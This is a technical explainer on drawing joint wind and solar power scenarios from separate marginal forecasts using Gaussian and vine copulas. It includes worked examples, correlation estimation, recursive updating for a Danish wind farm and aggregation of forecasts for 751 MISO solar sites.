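# Sampling joint scenarios from a copula-based forecast, and when the sampled correlations can be trusted

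## How a scenario is drawn from separate forecasts and a copula

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the values that a future quantity might take. Forecasters usually issue a separate distribution, called a marginal forecast, for each quantity, such as a wind farm's output at noon tomorrow, the same farm's output at one o'clock, or the output of another farm fifty kilometres away. A grid operator deciding how much reserve to hold needs scenarios, each of which gives every farm a value at every hour, with values that are plausible together. Forecasters draw scenarios from a joint forecast, which is a distribution over all the quantities at once.

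A copula is a joint distribution with uniform marginals. It describes only the dependence between variables, which the marginal forecasts lack, so it can be combined with any set of marginal forecasts to make a joint forecast. The mathematician Abe Sklar introduced the term in 1959, from the Latin for a link or tie. Forecasters often use the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from the multivariate normal distribution and has a correlation matrix as its only parameter.

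### What marginal forecasts leave open

Suppose two wind farms each have a normal forecast for noon tomorrow, with a mean of 100 megawatts and a standard deviation of 20 megawatts. All four joint forecasts in this table have these forecasts as their marginals.

| How the two farms move | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that the total is below 160 | Chance that both farms are below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
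| Exactly opposite | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Independently | 28.3 | 7.9% | 25% |
| Jointly normal, correlation 0.6 | 35.8 | 13.2% | 35.2% |
| In lockstep | 40 | 15.9% | 50% |

The expected total is 200 megawatts in every row because it doesn't depend on how the farms' outputs are related, but the risk of a shortfall does. If the correlation is 0.6, the chance of falling below 160 megawatts is 13.2%, but an operator who assumes independence would put it at 7.9%. Adding the farms' quantiles doesn't solve this problem. Each farm's 10% quantile is 74.4 megawatts, and twice that, 148.7, is the 10% quantile of the total only if the farms' outputs are perfectly correlated. If they are independent, the 10% quantile of the total is 163.8.

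Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, prove the general result for forecasts over two or more time steps. Any two continuous marginals, with cumulative distribution functions F₁ and F₂, can be coupled so that both quantities always sit at the same quantile, which gives the joint distribution function min(F₁, F₂). They can also be coupled by pairing each quantile of one with the opposite quantile of the other, which gives max(F₁ + F₂ − 1, 0). Both couplings leave the marginals unchanged, and every other joint distribution function with these marginals lies between these two, which are known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The probability that both quantities fall below their medians is one half under the first coupling and zero under the second, so it cannot be calculated from the marginals alone.

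The limit applies only to questions that involve several quantities. One marginal forecast, without a copula, is enough to calculate the chance that one farm produces less than 60 megawatts at noon. But many operational questions are about totals, maxima or runs of hours. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe a risk manager who has a distribution for each day's return and wants the probability that losses over five days exceed 5%. That probability depends on whether bad days tend to occur together or be offset by good ones, which the daily distributions don't show.

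### Sklar's theorem

Write F for the joint distribution function of n quantities and F₁, …, Fₙ for the marginal ones. By Sklar's theorem there is always a copula C such that

F(y₁, …, yₙ) = C(F₁(y₁), …, Fₙ(yₙ)).

If the marginals are continuous, there is only one such C. Scenario generation relies on the converse, which is that putting any marginals and any copula into the formula gives a valid joint distribution with exactly those marginals. For example, Patton (2012), in *Copula Methods for Forecasting Multivariate Time Series*, joins a normal variable to an exponential one through a Student's t copula and calls the result "strange but valid". A forecaster can therefore keep the best available model for each quantity and model the dependence separately.

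In terms of densities, the same formula gives the joint density as the product of the marginal densities times a copula density c(u₁, …, uₙ). The product alone would be the joint density under independence, so a combination of quantiles is more likely than under independence where c is above 1 and less likely where c is below 1.

The copula C is no longer unique when a marginal forecast puts positive probability on a single value, as with solar output at night or a wind farm's output in very light wind. The joint distribution then fixes C only at the levels that the marginal distribution functions reach. Sampling still works with any C that matches at those levels, but the data no longer determine a single one.

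Forecasts depend on information, such as yesterday's output and this morning's weather run, so the version of the theorem that matters here is conditional. Patton (2001), in *Modelling Time-Varying Exchange Rate Dependence Using the Conditional Copula*, extended Sklar's result to that case. With X for the information,

F(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = C(F₁(y₁ | X), …, Fₙ(yₙ | X) | X),

and C is again unique if the conditional marginals are continuous.

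X appears in every term on the right, so the marginal forecasts and the copula must all be conditioned on the same information. If one farm's forecast uses a weather model that another farm's forecast ignores, the formula need not produce a joint distribution with the intended marginals, as Patton warns in the 2012 chapter. Statisticians have a looser object for such mixtures, called the pseudo-copula. *An overview of the goodness-of-fit test problem for copulas* (2012) describes it as a distribution function on the unit cube with arbitrary marginals. A marginal model may still leave out any information that would not have changed its forecast. In Patton's equity data, past returns on one index did not significantly help to predict the mean return on the other, so each index could have its own simple model for the mean.

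In the theorem, the copula also depends on X, so the dependence between two farms can differ between stormy and calm days. The standard fitting method nevertheless uses a single copula for all days.

### PIT values and calibration

To learn about dependence from past forecasts, a forecaster needs to put forecast errors at different farms on a common scale. The probability integral transform (PIT) does this. The PIT value of a past forecast is the probability it assigned to an outcome at or below the one that occurred. If the forecast was normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the farm produced 110, the PIT value is 0.691, so the outcome was at the 69th percentile of the forecast.

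If forecasts for a continuous quantity are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match observed frequencies, their PIT values over many occasions are uniform between 0 and 1. A tenth of outcomes land in the lowest tenth of their forecasts, a tenth in the next, and so on. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) traces the criterion to Dawid in 1984 and its popularity to Diebold and colleagues, who in 1998 proposed plotting PIT values as a histogram. When PIT values are uniform, 90% intervals also contain the outcome 90% of the time. Peaks at both ends of the histogram mean that the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they are too wide.

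A flat PIT histogram can come from forecasts that are all wrong. Gneiting and Resin discuss an "unfocused" forecaster who knows the mean μ of a normal outcome with variance 1, but issues an even mixture of the correct distribution and a copy of it shifted by a fixed amount, up or down at random. The errors from upward and downward shifts cancel in the pooled PIT values, which are exactly uniform. Auto-calibration, the strictest standard, rules this out by requiring that among all occasions with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes behave like random draws from it. Forecasts should ideally have this property, but *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) finds that it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to check for real-valued outcomes. The paper ranks the definitions of calibration and finds that the ones that are easy to check are also weak.

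A forecast can also be calibrated without being informative. For example, a forecast that gives the long-run distribution of wind output every day is calibrated but nearly useless. Forecasters call a distribution sharp if it is narrow, and the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats calibration and sharpness as complementary requirements.

### Fitting the correlation matrix

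The Gaussian copula with correlation matrix R is the function

C(u₁, …, uₙ) = Φ_R(Φ⁻¹(u₁), …, Φ⁻¹(uₙ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ_R is the distribution function of a multivariate normal with means 0, variances 1 and correlations R. An entry of R is a latent correlation, because it relates normal variables inside the copula that nobody observes. With two quantities there is one such number, ρ. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, shows that raising ρ from −1 to 1 moves the copula steadily from the opposite coupling of the Perez-Diaz proof, through independence at zero, to lockstep.

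Zhang, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2024), in *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems*, estimate R from past forecasts and outcomes as follows.

1. For each past occasion and each quantity, evaluate the marginal forecast's distribution function at the outcome. This gives the PIT value u.
2. Convert u to a normal score, v = Φ⁻¹(u). If the marginals are calibrated, the scores for each quantity follow a standard normal distribution.
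3. Compute the ordinary Pearson correlation between the scores for every pair of quantities, over all the past occasions. The resulting matrix is the estimate of R.

Suppose that on one past day the first farm had a normal forecast with mean 80 and standard deviation 10, and produced 92. Its PIT value is 0.885 and its normal score is 1.2, which is the forecast error in standard deviations. The second farm had an exponential forecast with mean 30 and produced 60. Its PIT value is 1 − e⁻² = 0.865 and its normal score is 1.10. The day adds the point (1.2, 1.10) to the scatter plot, and ρ is the correlation of the points in that plot. Each combination of site and hour is a separate quantity, so two farms over 24 hours give 48 quantities and 1,128 distinct correlations.

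An outcome outside the whole range of its forecast has a PIT value of 0 or 1 and therefore an infinite normal score. Patton, who builds some marginals directly from ranked data, divides ranks by the number of observations plus one, which keeps the values strictly between 0 and 1. For a forecast with a lump of probability at zero, Gneiting and Resin use a randomised PIT value. When the outcome falls on the lump, they draw a number uniformly from the interval that the lump covers, which restores uniformity. But if two solar farms both produce nothing and each gets its own independent random number, the estimated correlation between the farms shrinks.

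R measures how the farms depart together from their forecasts, so it depends on how good the forecasts are. A small extension of an example in Gneiting and Resin shows this. Let the outcome at each of two farms be μ plus a local disturbance, where μ is a shared weather signal, and μ and the two disturbances are independent standard normals. A forecaster who knows μ issues a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1 for each farm. The normal scores are then the local disturbances, and their correlation is zero. A forecaster who does not know μ issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 for each farm. The scores then share the weather signal, and their correlation is 0.5. Both forecasters are calibrated, but each value of R is right only for its own forecasts. Someone who upgrades the marginal forecasts and keeps the old R, or who estimates R from the raw history of output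 instead of from PIT values, will usually get scenarios with too much dependence.

### Drawing a scenario

Sampling runs the same chain backwards, this time with today's marginal forecasts.

1. Draw a vector v from the multivariate normal distribution with means 0 and correlation matrix R.
2. Set u = Φ(v) for each component. The values are uniform one at a time and dependent together.
3. Set each quantity x to the quantile of its marginal forecast at level u, that is, x = F⁻¹(u).

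Most software carries out step 1 by drawing independent standard normals and combining them linearly. For two quantities with latent correlation ρ, it draws z₁ and z₂ independently, then sets v₁ = z₁ and v₂ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂.

For example, let ρ be 0.6. The first quantity has a normal marginal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the second has an exponential marginal with mean 50. If the random number generator returns 0.5 and −1.0, then v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1.0) = −0.5. Applying Φ gives u = (0.691, 0.309). The 69.1% quantile of the normal marginal is 100 + 20 × 0.5 = 110. The exponential quantile at level u is −50 ln(1 − u), which is about 18.4 here. The scenario is (110, 18.4).

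With ρ = 0, the same two random numbers would have given v₂ = −1.0 and a second value of about 8.6. The positive correlation raised the second value, but not above its median of 34.7. Even at a latent correlation of 0.6, a single scenario can easily have one quantity high and the other low. This combination of quantiles is 0.86 times as likely as under independence, according to the formula Meyer gives for the copula density. If both quantities had landed at the 69.1% level, the factor would have been 1.37.

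Repeating the draw a few hundred or a few thousand times gives a set of scenarios, and the share of scenarios in which an event happens estimates its probability. Setting every correlation in R to zero turns the procedure into independent sampling, the usual baseline for judging whether a copula has helped. To use a different copula, a forecaster replaces step 1 and, where necessary, step 2. A forecaster can also do without a formula for C by drawing values independently and reordering them to match the rank order of a set of past observations or model runs, called a rank template.

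### Latent correlation and output correlation

The latent correlation in the worked example is 0.6, but the Pearson correlation between the two columns of sampled outputs will settle at about 0.54. This drop is expected, because Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, and the exponential quantile function in step 3 curves the relationship. Even at a latent correlation of 1, when each quantity determines the other completely, a normal and an exponential variable have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.90.

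The difference between the latent correlation and the output correlation depends on the marginals. If both are normal, the two correlations are equal. If both are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, a latent correlation of 0.6 becomes an output correlation of 0.48. Since the marginals change with each new forecast, the Pearson correlation among scenarios can change from day to day while R stays fixed. Patton points out that the linear correlation depends on both the copula and the marginals, and computes it by numerical integration or simulation.

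Rank correlations avoid the difficulty because steps 2 and 3 apply only increasing functions, which preserve ranks. A rank correlation is therefore the same for v, u and x. Meyer gives formulas for two rank correlations under the Gaussian copula. Spearman's coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation of the uniform values u, equals (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), or about 0.58 when ρ is 0.6. Kendall's coefficient equals (2/π) arcsin(ρ), or about 0.41 for the same ρ. For two randomly chosen scenarios, it is the probability that the scenario with the higher value of one quantity also has the higher value of the other, minus the probability that it has the lower value. A coefficient of 0.41 means that both quantities are higher in the same scenario in about 70% of pairs.

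So 0.6, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.41 all describe the same dependence, but they are not interchangeable. A modeller who measures a Pearson correlation of 0.54 on outputs like those in the example and enters it into R as a latent correlation will get scenarios with a Pearson correlation of 0.49. For any continuous marginals, the modeller can test the sampler by comparing the Spearman coefficient of its output with (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

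### How a sampled correlation can be wrong

If the code is right but the sampled correlations still don't match the observed ones, the marginal forecasts may be miscalibrated. Miscalibration distorts the PIT values used to estimate R, and it distorts the quantiles in the last step even when R is right.

R may also be a poor estimate because history is short. With N independent past occasions, the standard error of an estimated latent correlation is roughly (1 − ρ²)/√N. For a true value of 0.6 and 100 occasions, that is 0.064, so estimates from 0.47 to 0.73 would be unsurprising. A large matrix is likely to contain many sizeable errors. Two farms over 24 hours have 1,128 correlations, and with 100 occasions about fifty of the estimates would fall beyond ±0.2 by chance, even if every true correlation were zero. If there are more quantities than occasions, the estimated matrix is singular. For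 example, a year of daily forecasts for ten farms over 48 hours supplies 365 points for 480 quantities, so some combinations of normal scores do not vary across scenarios. In the equity data, Patton found that ignoring the estimation error in the marginals made copula parameters look more precise than they were and made badly fitting copulas look acceptable.

Even when R is estimated well, the copula family can be wrong. The Gaussian copula treats high and low outcomes symmetrically, though real dependence is often asymmetric. It also has no tail dependence, so the link between two quantities fades as both become extreme. In a 2001 study of the mark and the yen against the dollar, Patton found that the two rates were more strongly dependent when the dollar was rising than when it was falling, a pattern the Gaussian copula cannot reproduce with any ρ. The 2012 chapter compares four copulas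 with constant parameters on daily returns from 1995 to 2011 for indices of large and small American companies, and Student's t copula fits significantly better than the Gaussian one. How much the choice of family matters depends on the question, because the copulas Patton compares are nearly the same in the middle of the distribution but differ in the joint tails. They differ most at rank correlations between about 0.3 and 0.7, and the two wind farms, at 0.58, are well inside that range.

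Dependence can also change after the fitting period, or vary within it. The exchange-rate study found strong evidence of a break in the conditional copula when the euro arrived. In the equity data, Patton's tests rejected every constant copula once they allowed for estimation error in the marginals. Two copulas with time-varying parameters, fitted on data up to August 2005, then outperformed all the constant ones on the following years, which included the financial crisis. A single R fitted to a mixed history averages the different correlations in it. If two farms have a latent correlation of 0.9 on stormy days and 0.3 on calm ones, in equal numbers, the estimate will be close to 0.6, which is correct for the year as a whole but too low for stormy days and too high for calm ones. Besher and colleagues still list uncertainty in evolving dependence among the unsolved problems of probabilistic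 forecasting.

Last, there may be too few scenarios. This problem is separate from a short history, although the same formula applies. With a latent correlation of 0.6, the correlation of the normal scores has a standard error of 0.09 in a set of 50 scenarios and 0.009 in a set of 5,000. Rare events need more scenarios, since a set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no instance of an event with probability 1%. Patton draws 5,000 scenarios per day to estimate the loss that a portfolio exceeds one day in a hundred, and a million for each level of correlation in a comparison that extends to one day in a thousand. Extra scenarios take little computation, but they only bring the sampled correlation closer to the value that R implies, even if R is wrong.

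## One wind farm over successive hours

A single wind farm is the simplest case, because the quantities being forecast differ only in the hour they refer to. Pinson, Papaefthymiou and colleagues (2009), in *From probabilistic forecasts to statistical scenarios of short-term wind power production*, generated scenarios for a 21-megawatt onshore farm in northern Denmark. Their data, from March 2001 to April 2003, contained 16,900 forecast series, issued hourly and each covering the next 43 hours.

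A program called the Wind Power Prediction Tool first calculated a point forecast for each series from weather forecasts and past output. Quantile regression, which estimates each quantile separately and assumes no particular shape for the distribution, then gave 19 quantiles for every hour, from 5% to 95% in steps of 5%. Pinson and colleagues set the ends of the distribution at zero output and full capacity and used an exponential tail for the outermost 5% on each side. They joined the resulting 43 marginal forecasts with a Gaussian copula.

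### Ramps and stored energy

Forecasters usually plot such marginals as a fan of intervals around the point forecast. If every hour has a 90% interval, the chance that actual output stays inside all 43 of them is 90% if output falls at the same quantile in every hour, but about 1% if the hours are independent. Bessa (2015), in *From Marginal to Simultaneous Prediction Intervals of Wind Power*, proposed intervals that must contain the whole path with the stated probability. A path inside these intervals can still climb steadily or swing up and down every hour, and the difference matters to an operator who plans for ramps (large changes in output over a short time) or to the owner of a storage plant.

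Suppose the forecast for every hour of a day is normal, with a mean of 10 megawatts and a standard deviation of 3. Two rows of the table use the exponential correlation exp(−|j − k|/ν) between hours j and k, where a larger range ν makes the correlation fade more slowly.

| Dependence between hours | Correlation of adjacent hours | Chance of a change of 5 MW or more from one hour to the next | Standard deviation of the day's energy |
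|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 23.9% | 14.7 MWh |
| Exponential, ν = 1 | 0.37 | 13.8% | 21.2 MWh |
| Exponential, ν = 7 | 0.87 | 0.1% | 46.7 MWh |

If the last row is the true one, independent sampling produces far too many ramps and far too little uncertainty about the day's energy. Both errors occur because an independent scenario can be at its 90% quantile at noon, at its 10% quantile at one o'clock and near the top again at two, so the path is jagged and its highs and lows cancel in the total. A battery sized from such scenarios would be too small for a long spell of low wind.

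The two ranges in the table come from Girard and Pinson's *Diagnostic approaches for scenarios of short-term wind power generation* (2014). They generated two sets of wind scenarios with identical marginals but different dependence, and compared them using the energy score, which measures how far scenarios lie from the outcome and corrects for their spread. Lower scores are better. The jagged scenarios (ν = 1) scored 1.164 and the smoother ones (ν = 7) scored 1.146, a small difference given standard errors of 0.014. When they scored hour-to-hour changes instead, which tests ramps directly, the difference was larger, with 0.771 for ν = 1 and 0.613 for ν = 7.

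### Correlated errors and correlated output

A wind farm's output at noon is strongly correlated with its output at one o'clock because windy spells last. Most of that correlation is already in the marginal forecasts for the two hours, which are both high when wind is forecast. The copula should add only the dependence between the forecast errors, expressed as PIT values.

Suppose that predictable weather accounts for 80% of the variance of output, with a correlation of 0.95 between adjacent hours, and that forecast errors make up the other 20%, with a correlation of 0.5. The correlation of output is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, but the right entry in the copula's matrix is 0.5. A forecaster who entered 0.86 would get scenarios in which the unpredicted part of an hourly change was only about half its proper size. (Models that learn from raw history face a version of this problem, which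 a later section takes up.)

Forecast errors persist from hour to hour for physical reasons. If a weather front arrives three hours late, the forecast is wrong in the same direction for all three hours. *Modeling of spatial dependence in wind power forecast uncertainty* (Papaefthymiou and Pinson, 2008) makes the same point about regions, where a mistimed front causes related errors over a wide area but a poorly predicted local effect does not.

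The dependence between forecast errors at different hours also changes with lead time. Browell, Gilbert and Fasiolo (2022), in *Covariance structures for high-dimensional energy forecasting*, plotted the correlation matrix of errors up to 48 hours ahead for Scotland's wind fleet, about 10 gigawatts in all. The band of high correlation along the diagonal widened with lead time, because errors lasted longer further into the forecast. This change can't be seen in the correlation between raw output at noon and at one o'clock, which is the same whether the forecast was issued one hour or two days earlier.

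### Updating the matrix every hour

Pinson and colleagues could have estimated one matrix from the whole record, but they expected the dependence to drift and updated it every hour. Let xₜ be the column of 43 normal scores from the newest forecast whose hours have all passed. The product xₜxₜᵀ is a matrix containing every score multiplied by every other, and the update is

Σₜ = λΣₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)xₜxₜᵀ.

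The forgetting factor λ is slightly below 1. The matrix starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so sampling is initially independent. A modified formula gives new data more weight at first.

For example, suppose the entry for the fifth and sixth hours is 0.60, and the newest scores for those hours are 1.5 and −0.5. The product of the scores is −0.75. With λ = 0.995, the entry becomes 0.995 × 0.60 + 0.005 × (−0.75) ≈ 0.593.

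A product from n hours earlier has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ, so old data fade gradually, with an effective memory of 1/(1 − λ), or 200 hours for λ = 0.995. Pinson and colleagues chose this λ because large weather systems move across Europe on a similar time scale. They admitted that the choice might seem arbitrary and knew of no theory that would give the best value.

A shorter memory tracks change faster but averages over less data:

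| λ | Effective memory | Time to absorb half of a sudden change | Standard error when the true correlation is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 hours | 69 hours | 0.071 |
| 0.995 | 200 hours | 138 hours | 0.050 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 hours | 693 hours | 0.022 |

The standard errors in the last column are too small for this farm, because they are correct only if each hour brings independent data. Forecasts issued an hour apart have 42 of their 43 hours in common and share many of their errors. If the score at each lead time has a correlation of 0.9 from one forecast to the next, the standard error for λ = 0.995 is about 0.15, three times the value in the table. A 43-hour matrix has 903 distinct correlations, and all of them have this kind of noise. The data are also nearly two days old when they enter the matrix, because the last hour of a forecast passes 43 hours after the forecast is issued.

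Forgetting old data makes the estimates noisier, so whether it helps depends on how much the dependence changes. In *Online Conditional Vine Copulas*, Jobelius Schulz, Hanck and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with a different copula and a similar kind of update. The updated model forecast about as accurately as one refitted to all the data at every step, except when the forgetting was strongest.

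One step remains before sampling. The diagonal of Σ should be 1, but it drifts from that value when the marginal forecasts are slightly miscalibrated. Pinson and colleagues therefore rescale the matrix to a correlation matrix:

Rᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ / √(ΣᵢᵢΣⱼⱼ).

*Probabilistic Forecasting of Temporal Trajectories of Regional Power Production* (2019) includes a similar normalisation. In the Danish data, the normal scores had an average standard deviation of 0.95. If the corresponding variance of 0.90 were left on the diagonal of the covariance matrix without rescaling, only 4.2% of scenarios would fall below the forecast's 5% quantile. Rescaling makes the scenarios match the marginal forecasts, but it cannot correct errors in those forecasts.

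### Results at the Danish farm

Pinson and colleagues first checked whether the normal scores were normally distributed. Averaged over the 43 lead times, the mean was 0.002, the skewness −0.20 and the excess kurtosis 0.36, so the distributions were slightly skewed to the left and had somewhat heavy tails. They attribute this to imperfect calibration when output is low. These statistics describe each lead time separately, and scores that are normal at each lead time can still have a joint distribution that isn't normal.

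They then drew 10,000 scenarios per forecast and found that the share falling between each pair of neighbouring quantiles was close to the ideal 5%. This is a useful check on the code, but any correlation matrix with ones on its diagonal would give similar shares, including the one for independent sampling. Pinson and Girard (2012), in *Evaluating the quality of scenarios of short-term wind power generation*, later criticised verifying scenarios only through their marginals.

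The evidence on dependence comes from comparing the matrix at two moments. After 300 hours of data, errors at lead times between 12 and 32 hours were highly correlated, but after 2,500 hours that pattern had gone. Pinson and colleagues suggest that the weather forecasts had missed a daily cycle in the wind, and they take the change as an argument for tracking the matrix over time. But 300 hours is less than two weeks, and a few mistimed weather systems could leave a similar pattern in so short a record. The paper shows that the estimated matrix changed, but not that tracking the changes improved the forecasts, because it does not use a joint score to compare the scenarios with ones sampled independently or from a fixed matrix.

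### Hours at zero or full output

Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, describes the turbines at Klim, a Danish farm that also has a capacity of 21 megawatts. They produce nothing below a wind speed of 4 metres per second, reach full power at 16 and shut down for safety at 25. Output can therefore stay at exactly zero or exactly full capacity while the wind varies, and Pinson notes that a forecast may need to assign a positive probability to each of those two values, as rainfall forecasts do for zero.

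The marginal distributions in the 2009 paper put no probability on any single value, so an hour of exactly zero output has a PIT value of 0 and an infinite normal score unless the forecaster moves the PIT value slightly above 0. If the forecast instead gives zero output a probability of 30%, every hour of zero output has a PIT value of 0.3, so the values pile up at 0.3 and none fall below it. If the forecast gives full capacity a positive probability, the values for hours at full capacity pile up at 1.

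When a forecast gives zero output a positive probability, the copula is no longer unique, which affects estimation but not sampling. If that probability is 30% in each of two hours, the ordinary probability integral transform (PIT) turns every zero into 0.3. The randomised PIT would replace each 0.3 with a random number between 0 and 0.3, which weakens the estimated correlation. With a latent correlation of 0.9 and independent random numbers, the estimate falls to about 0.81.

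A forecaster can avoid this loss by fitting the Gaussian copula by maximum likelihood. This method treats each calm hour as a normal score somewhere below −0.52, the 30% point, and finds the correlation that makes the observed runs of calm and windy hours most probable. The data don't show where below −0.52 each calm hour's score lies, so the fit relies on the assumption that the copula is Gaussian there.

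### Matrices with few parameters

The exponential formula replaces 903 separate correlations with one range parameter. Pinson generally recommends a parametric structure like this, and would use the sample matrix only when there are few quantities and many observations. A formula greatly reduces sampling noise, but it is wrong wherever the real dependence has a different shape.

Tastu, Pinson and Madsen (2015), in *Space-time trajectories of wind power generation*, modelled 645 quantities, one for each of 15 zones of western Denmark at each of 43 hours. They worked with the precision matrix, the inverse of the correlation matrix, in which an entry is zero when two quantities are independent given all the others. Almost every pair of quantities was correlated, but the precision matrix was mostly zeros because each zone and hour was directly linked only to nearby hours in the same zone and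 its four neighbours. Ten parameters described the whole structure, including a difference between west–east and north–south links. Danish winds are mostly westerly, so errors tend to travel east.

Tastu and colleagues fitted the models on 11 months of hourly forecasts and tested them on the next 11 months. They used the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the observed outcome, so lower scores are better.

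| Model | Parameters | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 853 |
| Correlation in time only | 1 | 410 |
| Sparse precision matrix | 10 | 318 |
| Sample correlation matrix | 207,690 | 268 |

A model with one parameter achieved 76% of the full sample matrix's improvement over independence, and a model with ten parameters achieved 91%. The sample matrix performed better than both because it was estimated from 8,016 forecast series. Tastu and colleagues did not expect it to keep this advantage once the dependence had to vary with the weather, since each kind of weather would have only a fraction of the data.

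In a simulation by Browell and colleagues, a rigid formula did much worse than the noisy sample matrix, and a flexible formula did better than both. They drew 5,000 samples of 51 quantities whose correlations lasted longer at later lead times, and measured how far each estimated distribution was from the true one. The divergence was 3.07 for a formula with a constant range, 0.27 for the sample matrix, and 0.14 for a formula whose range varied smoothly with lead time.

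On the Scottish data, with 18 months for fitting and six for testing, the flexible model had a logarithmic score of 15.5, against 19.9 for the constant one. The sample matrix was so close to singular that its score was infinite. Differences in the energy score were not significant. The flexible formula does not always give a valid correlation matrix, so Browell and colleagues sometimes had to substitute the nearest valid one. Simpler forms remain in use, and *Uncertainty quantification for critical energy systems during compound extremes via BMW-GAM* (2026) uses a Gaussian copula with one range for space and one for time.

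With few parameters, a forecaster can also let the dependence vary with the weather expected tomorrow, whereas a recursive estimate can respond only after the errors have happened. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-driven Dynamic Temporal Correlation Modeling Framework for Renewable Energy Scenario Generation*, go further and train a neural network to produce a whole correlation matrix from each day's weather forecast. They argue that correlation between hours is stronger in stable weather than in changeable weather. Pinson and colleagues had expected errors to be more interdependent when the weather was hard to predict, because a mistimed front causes errors in many hours together. The two claims are not quite in conflict, since Dong and colleagues reason from fluctuations in output and Pinson and colleagues from errors in timing, but even the direction of the effect is hard to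 guess.

### Vine copulas

All these matrices belong to a Gaussian copula, whose shape may be wrong. A vine copula is a more flexible alternative that builds the joint dependence from copulas for two variables at a time. The D-vine is a natural arrangement for successive hours. Its first layer links each hour to the next. The second links hours two apart, given the hour between them, and so on until the last layer links the first and last hours, given all the hours between them. A 43-hour path needs 903 of these pair copulas, and each can come from a different family. One pair can have lower tail dependence, so that very low output in one hour makes very low output in the other likely, while another pair has none. If every pair copula is Gaussian, the whole vine is a Gaussian copula.

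*On the Quality of the Gaussian Copula for Multi-temporal Decision-making Problems* (Bessa, 2016) used vine copulas as the benchmark for wind power paths and concluded that a Gaussian copula with a suitable covariance matrix was enough. According to Browell and colleagues, the Gaussian copula with an exponential covariance beat the vine copula at two of three wind farms on both the energy score and the variogram score, which is based on differences between pairs of quantities.

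Three farms are a small sample, and the vine did better at one of them. The Gaussian copula was also very simple, while the vine had hundreds of components to estimate, so the Gaussian may have scored better because its matrix was less noisy, even if its shape was no closer to the truth. Both scores average over all days, so a copula can score well and still misjudge the rare occasions when output stays near zero for many hours, which matter most for reserves and storage.

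Other studies have favoured vines. Becker (2018), in *Generation of time-coupled wind power infeed scenarios using pair-copula construction*, compared two kinds of vine with a Gaussian copula for Belgian offshore wind farms and found the results promising, especially for D-vines. Jobelius Schulz and colleagues forecast electricity demand net of renewable output in five regions of Great Britain, one step ahead, through 2018. Their vine used covariates to vary the dependence, and it outperformed both a Gaussian copula and a vine without covariates. The gain may have come more from the covariates than from the vine, since neither benchmark could adapt to conditions. A Gaussian copula with the same covariates might have matched it.

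## The total output of 751 solar sites

Grid operators plan reserves around the total output of all the solar sites on their grid. But forecasts often cover only one site each, sometimes come from several vendors, and don't include how the sites are correlated. Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation*, used a Gaussian copula to combine such forecasts into a forecast of the total. Their data covered 751 solar sites served by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. Their copula linked different sites at the same hour, whereas the one for the Danish wind farm linked different hours at the same site.

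Each site had a forecast of 99 quantiles for every hour of the following day. Moradi and colleagues estimated the correlation matrix R from 11 months of 2019 and tested the results on the remaining month. They left out the night and the hours near sunrise and sunset when output was very low.

The table compares the copula with two simpler methods. One samples each site independently, and the other adds the sites' quantiles as if their outputs always rose and fell together. For each method, the table gives the coverage of its intervals for the total, meaning the share of outcomes that fell inside them.

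| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | 80% | 70% | 60% | Mean width of 90% intervals (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 13.7% | 10.9% | 9.3% | 7.3% | 874 |
| Gaussian copula | 78.2% | 69.7% | 59.7% | 50.4% | 7,438 |
| Adding quantiles | 97.2% | 90.3% | 85.9% | 80.2% | 14,727 |

Independent sampling failed badly. Adding quantiles gave intervals that were too wide, and between 9 am and 1 pm even the 60% intervals contained every outcome. The copula came much closer to the right coverage but fell about ten percentage points short at every level.

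### The variance of a total

Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of the forecast for site i, and ρᵢⱼ the correlation between sites i and j in the joint forecast. The variance of the total is

Var(total) = Σᵢ σᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ.

If every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ, this becomes

Var(total) = (1 − ρ)A + ρB, where A = Σσᵢ² and B = (Σσᵢ)².

Independent sampling corresponds to a variance of A, and adding quantiles to a variance of B. For n sites of equal size, B/A is n. If interval widths are proportional to standard deviations, the widths in the table give B/A = (14,727/874)² ≈ 284, so the 751 sites behave like 284 equal ones. The average correlation in the copula's scenarios follows from the same widths:

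ρ = (7,438² − 874²) / (14,727² − 874²) ≈ 0.25.

The calculation assumes that every pair of sites has the same correlation. If correlations vary, 0.25 is an average that gives more weight to pairs of large, uncertain sites. The calculation also assumes that the totals are nearly normal. This seems reasonable because the three methods' 90% intervals are 1.93 to 1.99 times as wide as their 60% intervals, and the ratio for a normal distribution is 1.95. Repeating the calculation at the other three levels gives 280 to 296 effective sites and a correlation of 0.24 to 0.27. These figures are still rough because the widths are averages over hours with very different amounts of sun.

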